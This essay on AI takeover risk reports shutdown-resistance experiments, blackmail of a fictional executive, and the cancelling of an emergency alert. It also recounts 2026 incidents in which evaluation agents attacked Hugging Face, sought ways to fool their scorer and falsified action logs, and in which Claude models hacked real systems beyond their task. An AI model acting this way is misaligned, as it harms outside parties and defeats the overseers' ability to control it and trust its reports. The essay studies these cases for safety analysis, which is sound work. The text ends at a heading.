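AI systems could take over only if they had both the disposition and the capability to do it. Disposition means whether a system, given the chance, tends to ignore the limits people set, resist being stopped, hide its conduct, or pursue aims beyond its task. Capability means whether it would succeed. A system can have one without the other. Evidence about disposition comes from staged experiments and, since July 2026, from real break-ins, while most evidence about capability comes from timed tests.

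### Experiments in staged situations

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave AI models a series of simple maths problems and a command for fetching the next one. Partway through, each model saw a notice that its next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. OpenAI's model o3 interfered with the script in 79 of 100 early runs, and in 7 of 100 when the researchers instructed it to allow the shutdown. The team later tested thirteen models, and the highest rate of resistance by any model in any version of the test was 97%.

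The drop from 79 to 7 suggests that most of o3's resistance occurred because it was trying to finish the maths and its instructions didn't make clear which order took priority. That is less sinister than a wish to survive, but Russell's coffee robot illustrates the same mechanism. The remaining 7 runs are harder to explain by unclear instructions.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophical critique, argues that one could take most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models as evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes the claim that some present systems resist shutdown in some situations, which the experiment supports, from the much stronger claim that some future systems will resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. A maths quiz provides little evidence about the stronger claim, because nothing in it gives the model a serious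 reason to accept being switched off.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study, also from 2025, used higher stakes. The researchers put sixteen models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm. A model could learn from the inbox that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. In an even more artificial scenario, many models cancelled an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints a passage in which Anthropic attributes this conduct to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion, and acknowledges that it knew of no such case in real use.

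The scenarios were contrived. The researchers supplied the secret, the deadline and the victim, and ruled out less harmful options, so a model trained on a lot of fiction might have been continuing a familiar story. Anthropic checked this by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. If it had only been playing along with a story, one would expect the opposite. But this reasoning assumes that a model's written conclusions reveal what drives its behaviour, which Anthropic later had reason to doubt.

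By the end of 2025, researchers knew that many models would use harmful means to achieve a goal when someone presented those means to them, but not whether models would look for such means on their own.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a particular program through a specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the outside world. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat, discovered that they could leave messages for each other, and within days were attacking Hugging Face, a company whose platform people use to share AI models and data.

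Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board in under a week. About 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

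Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task, so they had no need to steal the answers. But they wrongly expected an automated scorer to also check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating. Hundreds of agents therefore tried to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues.

These agents gained access to another company's servers and obtained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Nobody had asked them to do either, but the access helped them get a better score. This is instrumental convergence in a real computer network, and it is much better evidence than a simulated robot with a Lego brick. The agents also cooperated on a scale that few people had expected. One agent coordinated much of the work and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board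 while it was active. Others recruited agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own chances of passing.

That last detail doesn't fit the common picture of a machine that tries to preserve itself. METR attributes it to a belief that the research would be widely useful and a general inclination to help "peers". But Bostrom lists self-preservation only as a means to other goals, and an agent that expects others to carry on the same project can give up its own existence. This is worse than self-preservation for people trying to contain a group of such agents, because shutting down any one of them achieves very little.

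The evidence on concealment is mixed. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's data showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified entries. All the falsifications METR found were small and obvious tests, though it could not rule out subtler ones. The reasoning METR saw was about deceiving the automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026), a short summary published under the same title, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. One of the worst cases was a malicious code change with a misleading description. The rarity of this motive is reassuring, but agents that can falsify their records could also mislead human investigators, who rely on the same records.

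METR's inquiry had serious limits. The investigators couldn't run experiments on the model behind most of the activity, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. They had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text noted. The agreed questions also left out how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, which is the largest gap in the evidence for anyone worried about takeover.

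### Recklessness without concealment

Nine days after OpenAI first disclosed the attack, Anthropic announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth case. In all four, Claude was doing a hacking exercise and had been told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left it connected. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released products.

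In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most people install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Along the way, it needed a phone number to register an email address, so it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy the number. Nobody had given it the goal of getting money. It sought money because that would help with its task, just as the drug system in Carlsmith's kind of scenario would seek more computers.

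Throughout the incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely took these statements at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but it withdrew this view in its fuller assessment that September. Its researchers had restarted the model from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the preceding history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

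Anthropic concluded that the models interpreted the evidence in a biased way to justify carrying on, and that they recklessly kept trying to solve the task even when this could do harm. The degree varied between models. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and it went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped by itself once it realised that its target was real, but that may have been luck, because it continued in most of the reruns.

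The assessment found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between agents, and no goals beyond the assigned task. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. These findings are evidence against the idea that Claude was secretly working towards something larger, but they are weaker evidence that people would notice if a model went wrong. When Anthropic later tested its monitors, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but one that reviewed the models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's mistaken claim to be in a simulation had misled that monitor as well, without any apparent plan to deceive it.

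The evidence is mixed on whether this behaviour is fading as models improve. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may overstate the danger. In simulations that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software that other people will install, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. AISI also found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

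In another incident, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet while AISI was testing it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that this time the testers had connected the model on purpose. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Most of the well-documented cases come from hacking tests in which the safeguards are off and the model is told to attack something. Anthropic thinks such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use, which is plausible, but it also admits that its testing before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

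### How capable are they?

METR usually measures capability by time horizon, a metric introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. This doesn't mean the model works for an hour, or that anyone could safely leave it unsupervised for that long.

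The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It also finds that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth in a year. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, an independent reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), supports the growth rate more than the horizons themselves. The doubling time changed by less than 10% however he handled uncertainty in the human timings, but a systematic error in those timings could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

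Ramez Naam thinks the error is far larger for real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program checks it. But if real-world horizons were 33 times shorter and doubled just as quickly, they would lag by only about five doublings, or a year and a half. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply. If that continues, the lag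 will grow beyond a year and a half.

AI systems seem particularly weak at judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A takeover would involve many problems like these, and the system would have no automatic way to check whether its plan was good.

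Hacking is different because a break-in either works or it doesn't. It's also the first item on Carlsmith's list of ways to gain power. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had compromised the network without human help in every completed run.

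| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports these figures. It adds that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its simulated networks before. AISI's chief executive had expected the test to last a lot longer.

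The test favored the attackers in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, a setup error gave the models a head start. A real security team would notice some intrusions and remove the intruder. But the lack of safeguards is little reason to discount the results when judging takeover risk, because a company's internal models may also run without the public safeguards, as the models in the July incidents did. On a separate test with real software and hardware, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of those in the top "elite" tier.

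### Could present systems cause a loss of control?

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, which it defined strictly as one with no clear path to regaining control. But it found that systems were improving at relevant abilities, such as working autonomously. It also warned that models had become better at telling tests apart from real use, which makes test results harder to trust.

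The experts made that judgement before nearly everything described above except the 2025 experiments. At that time, no model had completed even AISI's easier network, and no company had disclosed the July break-ins. The part about hacking is now out of date, but the overall conclusion may well still be right, because escaping human control permanently would take much more than breaking in. A system would need to keep itself running on computers that other people own and pay for, stay ahead of defenders who know about it, and make sound decisions for months without feedback from a scorer. No published test has shown a model doing all this, and METR's results on judgement suggest that the last part would be hard.

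The 2026 incidents reveal much more about AI systems' dispositions than the staged experiments could. They show that AI systems do take harmful actions that nobody authorised, against real targets and sometimes in large groups. On the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, each incident was still a deviation, well short of a national emergency. The agents were trying to pass a test or capture a flag, and investigators found no sign that any of them aimed to gain power for a purpose that would outlast the exercise.

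No one has observed a sustained bid for power, in which a system gains a foothold and works to keep and extend it against people trying to take it back. The attack on Hugging Face ran for about three days and faded on 12 July, when a large share of the agents' runs ended, including those of the attack's main coordinators. METR doesn't know why so many stopped at once. OpenAI has disclosed that agents went on compromising its infrastructure after 13 July, a period METR's inquiry did not cover.

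## Why is the worry dismissed as science fiction, and do the dismissals hold?

Nobody has watched an AI system make a sustained bid for power, so most people know machine takeover from novels and films. Critics often treat that as a reason to dismiss it. Calling the idea science fiction is a weak argument, but critics often raise better objections too: that talk of takeover distracts from present harms, that it serves somebody's interests, that AI will spread slowly like other technologies, and that people will have plenty of chances to step in.

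### From Butler's letter to Skynet

Samuel Butler first raised the idea in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. He reasoned that machines evolve as animals do, but much faster, because people improve them. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that has destroyed most of its machines for fear that they would one day rule. Butler was at least partly joking, and he did not explain how a machine could come to want anything.

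Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first performed in 1921, introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. The director of its robot factory, an early example of a developer with good aims, wants to free humanity from drudgery. Customers buy the robots as workers and then as soldiers, and a scientist alters them to be more like people. The robots kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

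Scientists took up the idea soon after the first computers were built. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing argued that a machine able to learn from experience would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", since machines wouldn't die and could improve their thinking by talking to each other. He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, and cited *Erewhon* as an account of how that might happen.

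Norbert Wiener described the problem now called reward mis-specification in the journal *Science* in 1960, decades before robots were trained with rewards. He warned that a machine may act so fast that people learn what it is doing only when it's too late, much as a driver may hit a wall before managing to brake. People had therefore "better be quite sure" that the purpose they give such a machine is the one they really want. His illustration was Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to fetching water and can't make it stop.

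The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, argued in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual task. A machine that outdid people at every intellectual task could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention humanity would need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good found it curious that people seldom made this point outside science fiction, and wrote that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously".

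Stanley Kubrick later consulted Good for *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which the ship's computer, HAL, kills most of the crew after two of them discuss disconnecting it. In *The Terminator* (1984), a defence network called Skynet starts a nuclear war and sends robots to hunt the survivors. Novelists influenced scientists, who in turn influenced film-makers, but the scientists' reasons don't depend on fiction. Turing's argument about learning machines would be just as strong if Butler had never written anything.

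### Why a story is not evidence

Judging a claim by its origin rather than the reasons for it is known as the genetic fallacy. H. G. Wells described a Martian invasion in 1898 and atomic bombs in 1914. No Martians have invaded, but the physicist Leo Szilard read the atomic novel in 1932 and conceived of the nuclear chain reaction the following year. Somebody who knew only that both ideas came from Wells would have needed some physics to tell which one to worry about. Wells also got details wrong, such as bombs that go on exploding for days, so a story can be right in outline even if nearly everything a film-maker would want to show is wrong.

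Stories affect what people find believable. Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks describes a good-story bias. People get much of their sense of the future from films and novels, so they tend to overrate the futures that make a good story. He suggests that films rarely show humanity suddenly going extinct, with no warning and no successor, because it wouldn't be entertaining. But that may be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots.

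Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related point in a 2007 essay about generalising from fictional evidence. Authors choose the events in a story for their effect, so watching twenty robot revolts on screen gives no evidence about real ones. He thinks the films harm discussion even among people who know this. When a conversation opens with *The Terminator*, people tend to argue about whether the future will resemble that film instead of considering the other ways things might go.

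Vivid detail makes the problem worse because it can make a story seem more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations in the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* relations would break off. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together can never be more likely than one of them alone. This should also make readers careful with the stories that worried researchers tell. Nate Soares's scenario of nanomachines spreading unnoticed into every bloodstream is memorable because it is so specific, but that also makes it less likely than the broader claim that a vastly more capable system would find *some* way to win.

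Fiction can inflate the fear, but it can also make the fear look ridiculous. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) collected names that critics have given to concern about AI, including "Terminator-like fantasies", "Frankenstein complex" and "nerd Apocalypse". In 2009 a panel of the main association of AI researchers reported scepticism about "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". The panel also doubted Good's intelligence explosion, and its wording made it easy to forget that the idea came from a statistician.

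Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, complains that critics often attack the plot of a film and attribute it to researchers who have explicitly rejected it. In *The Matrix*, for example, machines farm human bodies for electricity, but Eden notes that a body produces about as much as a potato and takes a lot more to maintain. None of Joseph Carlsmith's six premises involves a robot army, so ridiculing the film, though fair, does not count against them.

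| | Typical film | Scenarios researchers describe |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Hatred of humans or a wish to rule them | Some unintended goal, with indifference to whoever is in the way |
| How it starts | A machine suddenly becomes conscious | Training goes slightly wrong, and people delegate more and more; consciousness isn't required |
| Means | Armed robots | Hacking, money, persuasion, hired laboratories, or control of services people depend on |
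| Warning | Open war from the first day | Good behaviour until resistance is useless, or a handover nobody notices |
| Who the machines are | One master computer | One system, or many that people have collectively lost control of |
| Ending | A few heroes find the weak point | People may get no second attempt |

A scenario isn't less likely because it has appeared in a film. Films exaggerate the machines' malice, but they also exaggerate humanity's chances, because audiences want a fight somebody could win. Some films are also closer to the research than the table suggests. Eden himself counts *2001* among the subtler and more rational ones. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the story, HAL goes wrong because it is ordered both to keep the crew informed and to hide the mission's real purpose from them. OpenAI's o3 model was in a similar position in Palisade Research's shutdown test. Even Skynet,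 in the 1991 sequel, attacks only after its operators try to switch it off.

### Stories as training data

Language models learn from human writing, including many stories in which AI turns on people. Fiction about takeover might therefore help cause the behaviour it describes, whereas H. G. Wells's fiction about atomic bombs could not affect how a bomb behaved.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues tested this by training language models on different amounts of text about AI behaving badly or well. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Models trained on more documents about misaligned AI made more misaligned choices. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. The further training that turns a raw model into an assistant weakened these effects but did not remove them.

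The result makes it more plausible that some of the blackmail in Anthropic's 2025 experiments came from models continuing a familiar kind of story. But the added documents were synthetic, and a small model's answers to test questions are very different from an agent's behavior over weeks of work. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also had an obvious reason unrelated to fiction, since they were trying to find out how the scorer worked. Even if every bad disposition did come from novels, the system would be just as dangerous to the people facing it, though the problem would be easier to fix because developers can choose what to put in the training data.

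### Trump and Huang in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of gambling with people's lives. Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI echoed him.

President Donald Trump answered on 14 September with a series of social media posts. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) quotes one in which he dismissed the idea that AI could seize the world and wipe out humanity as "a HOAX". RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) quotes another ridiculing the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". He compared the warnings to those about climate change and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The marching robots come from the left-hand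 column of the table. Amodei's essay had instead warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet.

By November, Trump had softened. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (Reuters, 2026) reports that he told *60 Minutes* "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. The change was smaller than it looks, because *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) reports that he was already not against some guardrails the day before the hoax posts. But a risk that can be managed is not a hoax, and Trump did not explain what had changed his mind about the danger, if anything had.

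Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the maker of most of the chips that advanced AI runs on, was more careful in his dismissal. In a CBS interview reported by Hong (2026) in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, Huang said there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. He also said that concerns about AI safety were legitimate, and that companies should put engineering effort into safety and verification and go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should".

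Huang's figure covers only the end of the world by 2030, so it leaves out a takeover in 2035, or one in 2029 that most people survive. Engineers would not normally put the chance of any complicated failure at exactly zero, and Huang offered no calculation. If he meant only that extinction within four years is very unlikely, many worried researchers would agree with him. In his advice about speed, he also assumes there is something to be careful about.

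Politicians on both sides compared AI to Frankenstein's monster that week, so the comparison evidently can't settle whether the danger is real. Times of Oman's *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) reports Vice President JD Vance's criticism of companies that warn about systems they keep building. Hale (2026), in *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'*, describes lawmakers who wanted safeguards before the midterm elections. Vance's complaint has some force as a charge that the companies are inconsistent. If the systems really are dangerous, the obvious conclusion is that the companies should stop building them.

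### Does it distract from present harms?

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has called the existential warnings a diversion by the same people who put money into AI companies. These critics are concerned about harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, renewed the complaint during the September alarm.

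*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the argument into steps and checks each one. The steps are that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, helps companies steer attention to the future, and draws politicians towards laws about systems that don't exist yet. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills about present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed the one about catastrophic risk, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist, since removing bias from training data, for example,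 may do little to prevent a takeover.

One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so independent experimental evidence is useful. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published three survey experiments in 2025 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. Participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

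This is good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because parliaments have limited time and newspapers have limited space. Neither the experiments nor the 2024 laws cover a month like September 2026, when warnings about extinction took up a great deal of both and may well have caused some distraction. But a claim about how to divide attention doesn't make a takeover less likely or give a developer a reason to risk one.

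A related objection is that people are the real danger. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries more about humans who use AI to oppress and kill other humans. That ranking is reasonable, but both dangers can be serious. Some critics go further and argue that AI is dangerous only when humans are reckless, greedy or careless, so ordinary measures against those failings will be enough to handle existential risk too.

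Swoboda and colleagues reply that one can trace any technological disaster to a human failing by going back far enough. If a laboratory loses control of a system, somebody was careless to build it or to delegate so much to it. When human failings are defined that broadly, the advice to deal with them is correct but useless, because people still need to know which failings matter. The drug company whose AI system outgrew its overseers would have to study takeover scenarios to find that out, which is the work the critics wanted to avoid.

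### Who benefits from the warning?

Huang said the warnings made no sense to him, so the people giving them "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". *The death of humanity* (Messer, 2026) says that everyone selling the story "is selling you something". *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse".

The suspicion has some basis. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising its power, and an established firm can often bear the cost of regulation better than a new rival can. But the accusers disagree about the motive. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If regulation would ruin the companies, they can't be asking for it out of greed. Huang instead thinks they want relief from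 laws that already apply to them. People can check his theory by reading the bills the companies support, but they would learn very little from them about whether machines could take over.

Some people also have a financial interest in dismissing the worry. Nvidia has become the world's most valuable company by selling chips for AI, so Huang has as much reason to downplay the danger as Amodei might have to exaggerate it. Yampolskiy quotes Upton Sinclair's remark about how hard it is to make a man understand something "when his salary depends upon his not understanding it". He also reports that senior researchers objected to a paper about deliberately malicious AI, contacting its authors because they feared it would harm future funding. Swoboda and colleagues add that the tobacco and energy industries usually minimised the risks of their products. Turing and Wiener had no AI company to promote,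 and Coxon gave up a job. None of this proves anyone right, but it rules out profit as a general explanation of the worry.

Philip Ball makes a more interesting version of the objection in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by exploiting old stories about intelligent machines and a myth of geniuses whose creations nobody else can understand. Journalists then assume that the builders must know best. Ball is right that being good at training a model doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects on civilisation. This is a reason to give less weight to insiders' unsupported opinions, including Huang's, and more to arguments and experiments that outsiders can examine. The attack on Hugging Face happened regardless of people's motives for discussing it.

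People can also promote scepticism to protect their own interests. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, distinguishes intellectual scepticism, which is meant to find out what is true, from politicised scepticism, which is meant to serve another goal, such as avoiding regulation. Tobacco companies, for example, only had to make the danger of cigarettes seem uncertain, not prove that cigarettes were safe. Baum describes similar campaigns over global warming and industrial chemicals. He expected the method to work well for superintelligence, because the subject is uncertain and there are many sincere sceptics to quote.

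In 2018 Baum thought that most of the scepticism was still honest. His main prediction was that large companies would have a strong profit motive to play down the danger. Events since then have only partly fit this prediction. Huang and Trump did play down the danger in September 2026, with regulation in mind, but the heads of several leading AI companies were asking for more oversight at the time. Baum's distinction is also easy to abuse. Yampolskiy compares "AI risk deniers" to people who deny climate change, although he admits that the evidence about future superintelligence is weaker and calls doubt about that "skepticism". Calling critics deniers, or worried researchers salesmen, avoids answering their arguments.

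### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have given one of the most substantial answers to the takeover argument without appealing to motives or films. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that its effects will depend on how institutions adopt it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

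"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and the even slower process of adoption. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work inside them. Hospitals and power companies have good reasons to be slower still, since their mistakes can kill people. On this view, society will have decades to adapt and many small accidents to learn from.

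Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power, arguing that humans dominate the planet because of their tools and institutions, and that those tools now include AI. They doubt that AI will ever be much better than teams of trained people with simple automated help at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people can control a system without first giving it perfect goals, by limiting its permissions, monitoring and auditing it, and building in automatic cut-offs, as engineers do with other unreliable parts. They also argue that a machine that would turn the world into paperclips because it was asked to make paperclips would fail at much smaller tasks long before anyone trusted it with a factory.

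That last argument works well for a machine that takes every order too literally, because small accidents would reveal the fault. It is weaker for the drug system described earlier, which behaves perfectly for years because its goal and its makers' goal happen to call for the same actions, and so causes no small accidents for people to learn from.

The evidence from 2026 supports each side on different points. METR found that AI systems remain weak at open-ended judgement, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, and the break-ins in July and afterwards were partly security failures that ordinary measures could fix. But slow adoption offered no protection in the Hugging Face case, because developers are always the first to use their own models, and they adopt them quickly. OpenAI had not released the model behind most of that attack, so it did its damage before any hospital or bank could be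 cautious about adopting it.

Slow adoption doesn't protect against a gradual handover either, because the bank, the ministry and the court might each take ten careful years to hand their decisions to machines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to do more and more of the work of supervising AI, and companies to have commercial and legal reasons to pay for it. If a competitor saves money by supervising less, that expectation depends on regulators. Calling AI "normal technology" is therefore partly a forecast and partly a recommendation, because AI stays normal as long as people insist on keeping control of it. A developer who accepted the whole essay would still have reason never to build a system that people could not overrule. The real disagreement is about restricting development itself, which Narayanan and Kapoor think would concentrate power in a few hands and leave society more fragile.

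### "We will have many chances to stop it"

The psychologist Steven Pinker allows that one can imagine a malevolent, all-powerful and tamper-proof computer. His solution is "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued in a 2023 essay that even a superintelligence would depend on people for energy, chips and buildings, and would therefore want to keep them alive, at least until the whole economy ran without human labour. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice that a computer was trying to kill them and turn it off. (By 2023 he thought AI did pose an existential risk, mainly through malicious use.)

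Swoboda and colleagues combine such remarks into one argument. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, give it access to terrible weapons, and then fail to shut it down. People could intervene at each checkpoint.

The number of checkpoints matters much less than whether one mistake can disable them all. Suppose there are five, each with an 80% chance of stopping the disaster. If they work independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But they probably aren't independent. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that people never recognise the danger, perhaps because the system hides it or because everyone profits from ignoring it. That would make all five checkpoints fail together, so the total risk is slightly over 10%.

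Swoboda and colleagues reject the later checkpoints because a superintelligence would, by definition, be far better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking, and so could get past each one. This reply is a little too easy because it assumes the machine has whatever ability each step requires. It is convincing for a superintelligence but much less so for a system only somewhat more capable than its overseers, which might need people to run the power stations for another twenty years. The later checkpoints are worth keeping against such a system, even though they might not stop a stronger one.

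They find the first checkpoint, the decision whether to build such a system, more promising, but they see two difficulties. First, developers have to recognise that the next system would be dangerous, although new abilities can appear without warning and nobody can yet read a model's goals from its internal workings. Second, competitors have to hold back too. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined. In September 2026 the heads of some of those laboratories called for a slower pace, which is progress, but Altman said they would need the government's help with international coordination, and Trump was telling the country that slowing down would please only China.

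Pinker's advice, "Don't build one," is therefore sounder than his confidence. Under the argument against risking a takeover, developers should follow that advice. They have the first chance to stop such a system, and this gives them no reason to expect that someone else will stop it later.

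## How likely is a takeover, and how good are the estimates?

Published estimates of the danger from advanced AI run from well under 1% to more than 50%. People often call such a figure their p(doom), short for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. But they have different catastrophes in mind, and many give no date. Carlsmith gave a 5% chance that humanity would be permanently disempowered by 2070, and Jensen Huang gave a 0% chance that the world would end by 2030, so someone could consistently hold both views.

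### The main estimates

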